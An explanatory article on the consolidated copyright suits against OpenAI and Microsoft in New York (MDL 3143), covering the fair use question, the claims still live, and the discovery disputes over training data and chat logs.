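# The OpenAI copyright litigation in New York (MDL 3143)

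## The lawsuits, how they were combined and where they stand

*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of federal lawsuits in New York in which authors, newspapers and other publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of copying their work without permission in order to build and run ChatGPT and Copilot. The central question is whether US copyright law lets a company train a language model on books and articles it has not licensed. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft argue that it does, because a model "learns" from the works and does not reproduce them. The publishers argue that such training is simply unlicensed copying, and that the resulting products compete with the originals.

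Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, now has that question before him. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked him to decide liability and fair use before any jury trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The book authors are litigating the same question alongside the news organisations. Stein had not ruled by early December.

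### Training, output and the law of fair use

A chatbot's developer can copy works at several stages, and the plaintiffs do not all challenge the same ones. In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) gives the parties' explanation of the process: the developer stores encoded copies of the works in computer memory, repeatedly runs them through the model with words hidden, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its guesses come closer to the missing words. Output is the text that the finished model writes for a user. Lawyers on both sides call it regurgitation when the output repeats training text word for word, or nearly so. In grounding, the product fetches web pages when the user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so it can use an article the model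 was never trained on, including one published the same day.

Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. Under the Copyright Act, a judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was; and the effect of the use on the work's market or value. Because fair use is a defence, OpenAI and Microsoft must prove it.

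In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but only if the judge certifies the class. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, which a judge can grant only if there is no real dispute over a fact that could affect the outcome. If a reasonable jury could decide such a fact for either side, the question goes to trial.

### The twelve original suits

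| Suit | Filing date | First court | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremblay v. OpenAI | June 2023 | Northern California | Novelists, led by Paul Tremblay |
| Silverman v. OpenAI | July 2023 | Northern California | The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors |
| Chabon v. OpenAI | September 2023 | Northern California | Michael Chabon and other writers |
| Authors Guild v. OpenAI | September 2023 | New York | A writers' association and authors of fiction |
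| Alter v. OpenAI | November 2023 | New York | Authors of nonfiction |
| The New York Times v. Microsoft | 27 December 2023 | New York | The newspaper's publisher |
| Basbanes v. Microsoft | January 2024 | New York | Two journalists who write nonfiction books |
| The Intercept v. OpenAI | February 2024 | New York | An online news organisation |
| Raw Story v. OpenAI | February 2024 | New York | Two online news outlets, Raw Story and AlterNet |
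| Daily News v. Microsoft | April 2024 | New York | Eight newspapers, among them the Chicago Tribune |
| Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI | June 2024 | New York | A nonprofit newsroom |
| Millette v. OpenAI | August 2024 | Northern California | A YouTube creator |

The book suits are proposed class actions, mostly about the material used to train the models. The California judge had already combined the three suits there, and the New York court had done the same with Authors Guild and Alter. The plaintiffs in these five suits are called the Class Plaintiffs. Basbanes has been on hold, waiting for a ruling on class certification in the New York author case.

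The news organisations sue for themselves, over millions of works. In the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (Brook, Van Nest, Hurst et al., 2025), the Times put its share at more than 10 million registered copyrights and the Daily News group at more than 4 million. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) gives a lower total of 10.8 million works for all the publishers now awaiting a ruling. The Intercept and Raw Story had no registered works to sue on, so they sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which does not require registration. It restricts the removal of copyright management information (CMI), such as the author's name, title and copyright notice attached to a work.

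Unlike the other suits, Millette concerns YouTube creators, whom the plaintiff wants to represent, and transcripts of their videos. The case is now called Petryazhna, after a new plaintiff, and the parties agreed to pause it until Judge Stein decides class certification or summary judgment in the other class suits.

### The Times complaint and OpenAI's first answer

The Times sued after months of licensing talks failed. It accused OpenAI and Microsoft of "unlawful use of The Times's work to create artificial intelligence products" (quoted in Hendrix). It asked for damages, which it estimated in the billions of dollars, and for the destruction of models trained on its journalism. The Times also objected to what the models wrote, and to Microsoft's Bing Chat and ChatGPT's browsing feature, which searched the web and returned long excerpts or summaries of articles, giving readers less reason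 to visit the newspaper's site.

The best-known part of the filing is Exhibit J, a set of one hundred examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, reproduced passages of Times articles. For each example, the Times gave the model a short passage from the start of an article, then printed the model's continuation beside the published text with the matching words in red. The complaint also includes a conversation in which a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking "Snow Fall", a 2012 feature about an avalanche, and asked for the first paragraph, then the next.

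OpenAI responded publicly on 8 January 2024. It called regurgitation a rare bug that it was working to eliminate, and said the Times appeared to have manipulated its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts of the articles it wanted reproduced. In its 26 February motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, that the results in Exhibit J had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and that nearly all the passages were already on other public websites. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, replied that the supposed hacking was only the use of OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying.

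These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. A model does not continue an article word for word over several paragraphs by chance, so Exhibit J is strong evidence that the training data included the text of those articles and that some of it could be extracted. OpenAI's point about other websites concerns where the text came from and does not change this. The exhibit is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users receive Times articles this way, because the Times chose the prompts and presented the successful results. OpenAI's answer was about frequency, but in early 2024 neither side had published a measurement of it. Measuring it required records of real conversations, which is why the News Plaintiffs later fought so hard for ChatGPT's output logs.

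### Why the panel combined the cases, and why in New York

By early 2025 OpenAI was defending overlapping suits on two coasts, under different schedules. It asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges who can send related cases to a single court, to move all twelve suits to the Northern District of California. Microsoft accepted either California or New York. Only the Millette plaintiffs agreed with OpenAI. The other plaintiffs who responded opposed combining the cases, but each group asked that any combined case go to the court where it had sued.

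They argued that the claims differ because the authors object to the use of novels and other books as training input, while the news organisations object to both input and output, including verbatim copies and detailed summaries of their reporting. The Intercept and Raw Story allege only the removal of CMI, not copyright infringement. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation accepted these differences but found that they did not matter much at this stage. Every plaintiff, even the YouTube creator, would need to learn how the defendants built and trained their models, from the same witnesses and the same petabytes of training data. A judge can put different claims on separate tracks. The panel wanted to avoid having two judges hear the same discovery disputes and rule inconsistently, above all on class certification.

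The plaintiffs also had two practical objections. The judges in California and New York were already coordinating informally, and the plaintiffs said the cases were too far along to gain from a merger. The panel praised the coordination but thought one judge would do better. The plaintiffs' lawyers weakened the second objection by conceding at the hearing that the parties had taken four depositions so far and that the class actions alone would need at least forty more. Much of the argument before the panel had consisted of lawyers blaming one another for failing to agree on how to share witnesses.

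In its order of 3 April 2025, the panel combined the suits as OpenAI had asked, but sent them to New York instead of the venue OpenAI wanted. Eight of the twelve suits were already in New York, six of them before Judge Stein, and he and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang knew the litigation well. The choice of venue also means that Judge Stein follows the precedents of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, and that an appeal from his fair use ruling would go there rather than to the Ninth Circuit in California.

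### What the merger covers

An MDL combines the pretrial work of several lawsuits but keeps the lawsuits separate. Under Judge Stein's *Case Management Order No. 1* (2025), dated 30 April, each suit keeps its own docket, and lawyers file their papers both there and on a common docket, 25-md-3143. Summary judgment is part of pretrial work, so Judge Stein can decide fair use in every active case. But under the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Lexecon*, a judge who receives a case through the panel cannot try it over a party's objection, and the case goes back to the court it came from. This rule does not affect the suits that began in New York. The Class Plaintiffs said in the joint statement that merging their complaints would not waive their right under *Lexecon*. The defendants called the right to split the class cases again "non-existent".

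Judge Stein rules on the motions that can end a claim or a case, and will decide class certification. Judge Wang runs discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony, and has also held conferences to help the parties agree on depositions. A party can object to her orders before Judge Stein, who does not decide the matter anew. When OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million chat logs, he upheld her rulings because they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. This deferential standard gives the magistrate judge considerable influence over what evidence is available when the court considers fair use.

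The news organisations proposed six attorneys from four firms for leadership roles. The defendants objected that "when everyone is a 'Leader' no one is a leader". Judge Stein appointed all six on 22 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025).

### Suits that came later, and one that came back

Ziff Davis, which publishes IGN and Everyday Health, sued OpenAI in Delaware on 24 April 2025, three weeks after the panel's order. OpenAI notified the panel, which made the case's transfer to New York final on 14 May. OpenAI then suggested either pausing the case because it had come so late or limiting it to claims the other news organisations were already making. Ziff Davis's lawyers replied scornfully that OpenAI had asked for one court to handle everything and now wanted to be spared the inconvenience. In an *Opinion & Order* of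 December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed some of the Ziff Davis claims, let others proceed and refused OpenAI's request to pause one. Ziff Davis is now one of the five News Plaintiffs, with the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept.

Encyclopaedia Britannica, with its dictionary business Merriam-Webster, and the media-data company Gracenote sued when discovery in the other cases was nearly over. On 21 April 2026 Judge Stein approved agreements to pause both suits until he has decided summary judgment in the active ones (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits*, 2026). The same law blog has followed three more newspaper suits. The panel conditionally transferred Emmerich Newspapers' case from Mississippi in the autumn of 2026; a conditional transfer becomes final unless a party objects in time. Boone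 Newsmedia's case was still in Mississippi in late November. USA Today sued after summary judgment briefing had begun, bringing the same three claims that remain in the Times's case against OpenAI. That makes its suit a natural candidate for the MDL, but no order adding it had been reported by early December.

In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon, who then had the case, dismissed the Raw Story suit for lack of standing and refused to let the plaintiffs try again (Loeb & Loeb, *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2024). Lack of standing meant that the two outlets had not shown an injury a federal court can remedy. Judge Stein declined to reconsider in June 2025. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit vacated the dismissal (McDermott, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). According to Raw Story (2026), the appeals court ordered the district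 court to allow an amended complaint and did not rule on the merits. The two outlets now rejoin a litigation in which the other news organisations have finished discovery and submitted written arguments on their motions.

### The schedule and the present stage

Settlement talks have failed so far. The California authors and OpenAI met before a magistrate judge on 18 June 2024 but did not settle, and later talks that included the Authors Guild plaintiffs, the Times and The Intercept also failed. In May 2025 the plaintiffs hoped to be ready for trial by 10 August 2026, but discovery made that impossible. By March 2026 the parties had taken more than 180 depositions, up from four a year earlier, had produced over a million documents, and expected to exchange 35 to 40 expert reports.

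Judge Stein granted a request for a few more weeks, moving the summary judgment motions to 4 September and the final replies to 6 November. He set no hearing date, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted at the time. A two-week extension followed, and both sides filed their oppositions on 23 October. OpenAI's opposition to the News Plaintiffs' motion ran to 37 pages, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The News Plaintiffs' opposition to summary judgment for OpenAI and Microsoft ran to 76 pages, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The same two-week extension would make the replies due on 20 November.

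On 6 November Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations that are not parties. According to Hendrix, the plaintiffs' supporters include the Association of American Publishers, the recording industry's trade body and the screenwriters' guilds, while those backing OpenAI and Microsoft include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and several technology trade groups. Writers' organisations are divided, with Authors Alliance filing in support of the defendants.

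One part of the briefing was still open in December. In November Judge Stein gave the News Plaintiffs until 25 November to move for summary judgment against OpenAI on grounding and output, with OpenAI's opposition due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Public reports do not yet show whether they filed. If they did, the motion will not be ready for decision until the second half of December at the earliest. OpenAI requested oral argument in its September brief, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), but no hearing date had become public by the start of December.

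Class certification will probably have to wait for the fair use ruling. In 2025 the Class Plaintiffs wanted certification first, with a hearing that November. In the joint statement, the defendants replied by citing the Google Books case, in which authors sued over Google's scanning of their books. The trial judge there certified a class, the Second Circuit undid the certification because a decision on fair use might make it unnecessary, and Google then won on fair use. The schedule of March 2026 had no certification stage between expert reports and summary judgment. The defendants wanted that order, but it also carries risks for them. If they win on fair use before Judge Stein certifies a class, the judgment will bind only the authors named in the suits. Others could still bring their own cases, though they would have to argue against the precedent. If the defendants lose, they will face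 the certification motion without their main defence.

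## What the plaintiffs claim and what the judge has let stand

The complaints contain about ten kinds of claim, and by December 2026 several were no longer in the case. Most of the rulings were on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The plaintiffs still have to prove any claim that survives. They cannot refile a claim dismissed "with prejudice", but they can fix and refile one dismissed "without prejudice".

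| Claim | Who brings it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works for training | Class Plaintiffs; News Plaintiffs except The Intercept | Live, awaiting the fair use ruling |
| Downloading pirated books | Class Plaintiffs | Live |
| Infringing outputs | Class Plaintiffs; News Plaintiffs except The Intercept | Live, except for the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over summaries |
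| Contributory infringement | News Plaintiffs except The Intercept | Dead, apart from Ziff Davis's option to refile over newer models |
| Contributory infringement by Microsoft | Class Plaintiffs | Microsoft moved to dismiss in September; no ruling reported |
| Vicarious infringement by Microsoft | Class Plaintiffs | In the 2025 complaint; no dismissal reported |
| Removing CMI | All five News Plaintiffs, against OpenAI | Live; OpenAI seeks summary judgment |
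| Distributing copies without CMI | Ziff Davis | Survived a motion to dismiss; the other news organisations' versions failed |
| Trademark dilution | The Times, Daily News group, Ziff Davis | Dead, with the same option for Ziff Davis |
| Misappropriation of news; unjust enrichment | The Times and Daily News group; Ziff Davis | Dead |
| Circumventing robots.txt | Ziff Davis | Dead |

### Copying for training

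The plaintiffs mainly claim direct infringement, meaning that the defendants themselves made unlicensed copies by collecting text and training models on it. The defendants' main defense is fair use, which courts usually leave until summary judgment, so the 2025 rulings did not decide it.

OpenAI argued that the oldest claims in the news cases came too late. A copyright owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the infringement or should have discovered it, and OpenAI had assembled the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020. It cited a November 2020 Times article reporting that GPT-3 had learned from nearly a trillion words of internet text. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 4 April 2025), Judge Stein held that an article about internet text in general did not show that the Times should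 have known OpenAI had copied the newspaper's work. He left OpenAI free to look for better evidence in discovery.

### Downloading books, and which models count

Unlike the news organisations, the authors also claim that OpenAI infringed their copyrights by downloading their books from pirate sites such as LibGen, whatever it did with the files afterwards. If the download is a separate infringement, a ruling that training is fair use might not excuse it. The money at stake is large. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors grew out of similar claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

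OpenAI objected that the claim over downloads was new. Judge Stein had told the authors to merge their complaints without adding causes of action, and OpenAI said the older complaints had always tied the downloads to training. On 27 October 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Stein let the claim stay. He reasoned that a complaint must set out facts but need not commit to a legal theory, and that the earlier complaints already contained the facts. The Alter complaint, for instance, had accused OpenAI of copying books "almost certainly from illegal sources". He decided only that OpenAI had fair notice of the claim and did not rule on whether the downloads were unlawful.

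OpenAI had more success in limiting which models the case covers. The authors had tried to include GPT-4V, GPT-4.5, the then-unreleased GPT-5 and all "derivatives" and "successors". Judge Stein struck these out and limited the authors to seven models: GPT-3, the standard and Turbo versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o with its smaller sibling, GPT-4o Mini. Microsoft wanted GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini removed from the case against it, arguing that only OpenAI had conceded they belonged there. The judge rejected that argument, writing that "Microsoft slices the baloney too thin." In December 2025 he also paused Ziff Davis's claims over nine newer models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5, because discovery into them would have delayed the other parties. His fair use ruling will therefore concern models that OpenAI released in 2024 or earlier, and plaintiffs who object to later models will have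 to argue that the same reasoning applies.

### Outputs: why a summary of a novel differs from a summary of the news

The authors' first claim over ChatGPT's output failed in California. In Tremblay and Silverman, they argued that everything ChatGPT writes is an infringing derivative of the books it learned from. In February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín rejected this argument and dismissed their vicarious infringement claim because they had not identified an output that resembled any of their books. She also dismissed their claims for removal of copyright management information, negligence and unjust enrichment. That July she dismissed the remaining state-law claim, for unfair competition. The claim of direct infringement through training remained because OpenAI had not asked her to dismiss it.

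The argument in New York has been about particular outputs. To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the output is substantially similar to the parts of the work that copyright protects. Judge Stein has applied this test to ChatGPT's summaries twice and reached opposite conclusions.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, complained in its suit about "abridgments", detailed summaries of its articles, usually in bullet points. In the April 2025 opinion, Judge Stein found that the examples arranged the facts differently from the original articles and used different sentences and phrasing. He ruled that no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar, and dismissed that part of the claim with prejudice.

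Six months later the authors showed the judge ChatGPT's summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its outline for an alternative sequel. OpenAI argued that the authors had attached no outputs to their complaint and that, in any case, these outputs were just like the news summaries. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the judge accepted the examples, which the authors had filed with their opposition, and held that a jury could find both substantially similar to Martin's work. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* quotes his opinion that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", though it did not recount every plot twist.

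The two rulings are consistent because copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. If a magazine reports that a prison company cut its guards' training, ChatGPT may repeat that fact in other words, even if the reporters spent months finding it out. But Martin invented Eddard Stark's execution, and a novelist's plot, characters and setting are expression when the novelist has developed them in enough detail. A summary can therefore take protected material without reusing a single sentence. Some elements of fiction are also free to use. Under the "more discerning observer" test, which Judge Stein applied to Martin's books, the judge must ignore stock characters, stock themes and abstract ideas, such as noble families fighting over a throne.

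The sequel outline goes further, because it does not retell any book Martin wrote. ChatGPT called the imaginary novel "A Dance With Shadows" and gave it a new Targaryen relative named Lady Elara, according to Winter Is Coming's *George R.R. Martin's copyright infringement lawsuit against OpenAI gains ground*. Since Martin invented neither the title nor Lady Elara, the similarity has to come from the world and characters that ChatGPT borrowed from him.

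Both rulings are narrow. News articles contain protected expression as well as facts, in their wording and in how the writer selects and orders those facts, so a long passage of close paraphrase could still infringe. Judge Stein ruled on only one exhibit from one of the News Plaintiffs, though OpenAI's September 2026 brief told him he had "already rejected" their claim that its models infringe by summarising facts. The authors have only survived a motion to dismiss, and the judge said he took no view on whether the Martin outputs were fair use. He also chose his examples from a fantasy novelist, which is the easiest case for the authors. The class cases include nonfiction writers, and much of what a summary takes from a history or a biography is fact.

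### Contributory infringement after Cox

The news organisations also made a fallback claim of contributory infringement. If a court decided that the person who types the prompt makes the infringing copy, this claim would hold OpenAI and Microsoft responsible for helping. In early 2025, a plaintiff in New York could prove contributory infringement by showing that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, of someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it.

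The defendants replied that the complaints identified no infringing users, that they had known of none, and that their products had many lawful uses. They based the last point on the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision, which protected the maker of a video recorder. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the claim proceed. He said that the hundred-odd pages of examples in the Times's Exhibit J and press reports of people extracting articles both made infringement by users plausible. He thought *Sony* was different because the company sold a machine and had no further contact with the buyer, whereas OpenAI answers each prompt itself, using a product it allegedly built from the plaintiffs' works.

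On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for that ruling. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider whose customers were sharing pirated songs. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. Cox still won 9–0. The court held that contributory liability requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the defendant either induced the infringement by actively encouraging it or supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide a service despite knowing about the infringement is no longer enough.

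The Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI after OpenAI asked for judgment on it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reported this on 25 June. The Times and the Daily News group tried to preserve the claim against Microsoft by amending their complaints to allege inducement and a tailored service. On 6 August Judge Stein refused because they hadn't shown the good cause required to amend so late. Microsoft (2026) quotes his reasoning in a later brief. He found that *Cox* "did not alter the viability" of those two theories, which the plaintiffs could have pleaded from the start, and that adding them now would mean reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent.

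The refusal was hard on the plaintiffs, who had little reason to try to prove intent while an easier theory was good law in New York. But the judge refused because discovery was over and the summary judgment motions were four weeks away. The order dismissed with prejudice the claims based on infringement by users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. The Times and the Daily News group then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft. Ziff Davis lost its active claim too, but the judge dismissed its paused claims over newer models without prejudice.

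### What the authors still say about Microsoft

The authors did not follow the news organisations. They claim that OpenAI infringed directly and that Microsoft contributed by investing billions of dollars and building the supercomputer that trained the models. When Microsoft asked them to withdraw the claim in August 2026, they answered that their complaint already described a service tailored to infringement, using words such as "bespoke" and "tailored".

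Microsoft replies that it tailored the machine to training, not to infringement. The authors themselves say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on public-domain books or paid for licences, and it could have done either on the same computer. That is difficult to answer, because under *Cox* the question is whether the service has substantial lawful uses, and the authors have pleaded some. An inducement theory looks no better, since, as Microsoft notes, the authors do not allege that it urged OpenAI to infringe.

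Vicarious infringement may be the more durable claim. It makes a defendant liable if it could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if it did not know about it. *Cox* did not change this law. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because it earned nothing directly from its customers' piracy, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. Microsoft is more exposed than Cox on profit, because the Times alleged that Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of the profits of OpenAI's operating company until it recovered its investment. Control is harder to show, because a large investor and supplier does not necessarily decide which books go into a dataset. Microsoft's September motion for judgment on the pleadings challenged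 only the contributory claim. Both the contributory and vicarious claims require infringement by OpenAI, so they would fail if the judge found that all of OpenAI's uses were fair.

### Copyright management information: who has been harmed?

One provision of Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI), and another forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI. Under both, the defendant must also have known, or had good reason to know, that it was aiding or concealing infringement.

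The news organisations first had to show that the loss of a byline from a private training file had injured them. The Supreme Court requires such an injury to be concrete and to resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Two judges in the same courthouse disagreed about whether it did. Judge McMahon found no concrete harm in Raw Story's case. Two weeks later, on 21 November 2024, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI to continue, though he permanently dismissed Microsoft from the case. He gave his reasons in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (Rakoff, 2025). He compared the injury to ordinary copyright infringement, which courts have heard since the eighteenth century. In his view, section 1202 "adds another stick to the bundle of property rights" that an author already holds, and interference with property is a harm even if nobody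 sees the altered copy.

Judge Stein adopted Rakoff's reasoning in April 2025 for the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. In the appeal that later revived Raw Story's case, OpenAI (2025) argued that infringement is the wrong comparison and that a mere risk of infringement is not a concrete injury.

The three news organisations had standing, but they also had to describe how OpenAI removed the CMI. The Times argued that OpenAI must have stripped out bylines and copyright notices in training, because ChatGPT's outputs carried none. Judge Stein thought this inference too weak, because the outputs were excerpts, and an excerpt can lack a byline even if the full article in the training data had one. He dismissed the Times's removal claim without prejudice. The Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting named the tools, alleging that OpenAI built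 WebText, an early training dataset, with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract the main text of a web page without its copyright notices. The judge let their removal claims against OpenAI proceed but dismissed those against Microsoft, because nobody had alleged that Microsoft removed anything.

The three distribution claims failed as well. Judge Stein read the law to require a complete or nearly complete copy, and the passages in Exhibit J were partial, almost all stopping mid-sentence. To avoid the same problem, Ziff Davis attached what it said were complete copies of its articles, some from ChatGPT and some from a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published on GitHub under a licence allowing anyone to redistribute it. In December 2025 Judge Stein let both its removal and distribution claims proceed.

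The Times again has a live removal claim, which it probably restored in its second amended complaint, filed in mid-2025. It could plead the claim again because the April 2025 dismissal was without prejudice. The third amended complaint, of August 2026, also contains the claim, but the Times filed that one to comply with an order that took claims out of the case, so it is unlikely to have added one there.

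### Did OpenAI remove the information on purpose?

In September 2026, OpenAI asked for summary judgment on the removal claims of all five News Plaintiffs. OpenAI explains in its brief that the raw file behind a web page contains thousands of lines of code, and that an author's name may be in a hidden field or in the instructions for displaying a byline. A model trained on such files would mostly produce code, so OpenAI ran scripts to extract the block of ordinary prose from each page. OpenAI says that any loss of bylines outside that block was a side effect.

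The legal argument is about the word "intentionally". OpenAI says that knowing some CMI would disappear is not enough, because Congress considered a bill that said "knowingly" but enacted a law that says "intentionally". Its best recent authority is *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), a Second Circuit decision that Judge Stein has to follow. The court ruled for a photo site that stripped the metadata from every image, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information.

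The plaintiffs' most useful allegation comes from the Center for Investigative Reporting's complaint. The Center alleged that Newspaper could extract authors and titles, but OpenAI chose not to use it that way so that its output would match that of Dragnet, which usually could not extract them. If the evidence supports this, the loss of those details would look more like a decision than a side effect. But the alleged motive was consistency between datasets, and in *McGucken* it counted in the defendant's favor that its motive was unrelated to infringement.

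The parties also dispute whether the removal helped or hid any infringement. According to OpenAI's brief, the News Plaintiffs argue that text extraction made pretraining possible, and that it hid infringement from users because a model trained on articles with their bylines would have reproduced the bylines too. OpenAI answers that pretraining is fair use, so there was no infringement to facilitate. On concealment, it says the plaintiffs' experts never tested whether a model trained on CMI would attach it correctly to regurgitated text. Its own expert examined the 68 alleged regurgitations that both sides had found in 108 million conversations and concluded that in 63 of them the user would have known the source anyway, often from the prompt.

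The missing experiment is a real gap in the plaintiffs' case, since their theory predicts something they could have measured. OpenAI's count is less decisive than it looks, because the source was not obvious in five cases and the law does not specify how many such cases are enough. Still, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had reason to expect concealment, and five examples in 108 million conversations are weak support for that. A fair use ruling for OpenAI on pretraining would defeat the argument about facilitating training, but would not by itself defeat the argument about outputs.

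### The claims that failed

The Times and the Daily News group accused the defendants of misappropriating "hot news", a state-law claim that dates from a 1918 dispute between wire services. The federal Copyright Act displaces most state claims about copying, but leaves room for this one when a competitor takes time-sensitive news and sells it as its own. In the April 2025 opinion, Judge Stein found that the plaintiffs' examples did not fit that description. Many of the prompts requested a specific article by name, and those in Exhibit J quoted from articles that were no longer timely. He also rejected the claim over Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, because ChatGPT had credited Wirecutter for its recommendations, which would have been worth little to the user otherwise. He accepted that the Times might have suffered real harm, but said it should seek a remedy under copyright law.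 Ziff Davis's unjust-enrichment claim against OpenAI failed in December 2025 for a similar reason.

The trademark dilution claims lasted longer. The newspapers said that ChatGPT damaged their names by attributing inaccurate text to them that they had never published. Judge Stein let the Daily News group's claim proceed in April 2025, and in December he let Ziff Davis proceed on one of seven brands, Mashable. The plaintiffs later abandoned these claims, and he dismissed them in the August 2026 orders.

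Ziff Davis's most novel argument concerned robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Ziff Davis said that OpenAI's crawler had ignored its instructions, violating section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a work. Judge Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler can read the page without a password or key, so the file does not control access, and ignoring it is not circumvention. Ziff Davis cited an older Pennsylvania case that was decided the other way, but there the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had followed the file's instructions and blocked users from seeing the pages. According to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, this was the first such decision in AI copyright litigation.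 It leaves publishers without a section 1201 claim when a crawler ignores robots.txt, though they can still sue for infringement over the copies it makes.

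## The disputes over chat logs, training data and deleted book files

The surviving claims depend on facts found only in OpenAI's records. The plaintiffs need the training data to show which of their works OpenAI copied, and the output logs (stored user conversations) to show what ChatGPT has written for actual users. They also want evidence of OpenAI's state of mind, because a copyright owner can collect up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, five times the ordinary maximum.

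OpenAI needs some of the same records, since it argues that regurgitation is rare and that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. But it resisted handing them over in bulk, saying that users confide in ChatGPT about their finances and immigration status, and that searching billions of conversations would cost too much. The plaintiffs thought OpenAI was using its users' privacy to hide damaging evidence.

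### Searching the training data in San Francisco

The Times first asked for documents about the use of its articles in training on 23 February 2024. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the data under rules the two sides would negotiate. That September its lawyer told Judge Wang that OpenAI had no tools to search the datasets efficiently and that searching them would take either side a very long time. OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts would search the data on laptops the company provided. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to set it up.

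In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say their lawyers and experts flew across the country to use the room because neither the Times's law firm nor the Daily News group's had an office in the city. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent ahead and shut down searches that were still running. On 20 November 2024 they told the judge that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one of the virtual machines.

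OpenAI calls the accusation false. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary cache drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only needed to rerun the searches.

Both accounts imply that the plaintiffs lost work, since they would not need to repeat the searches if the results were intact. Neither account describes any loss of the training data itself, so the plaintiffs could redo the searches, though this would take time and money. The remaining disagreement is about who was at fault, which the public filings do not settle.

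The loss strengthened the plaintiffs' argument that OpenAI should search its own data. They spent another three months negotiating which searches the company would run, and in June 2025 it produced some of the datasets they had asked for. OpenAI, in turn, says that the Times secretly deleted records of the newspaper's extensive internal use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court.

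### The order to keep deleted chats

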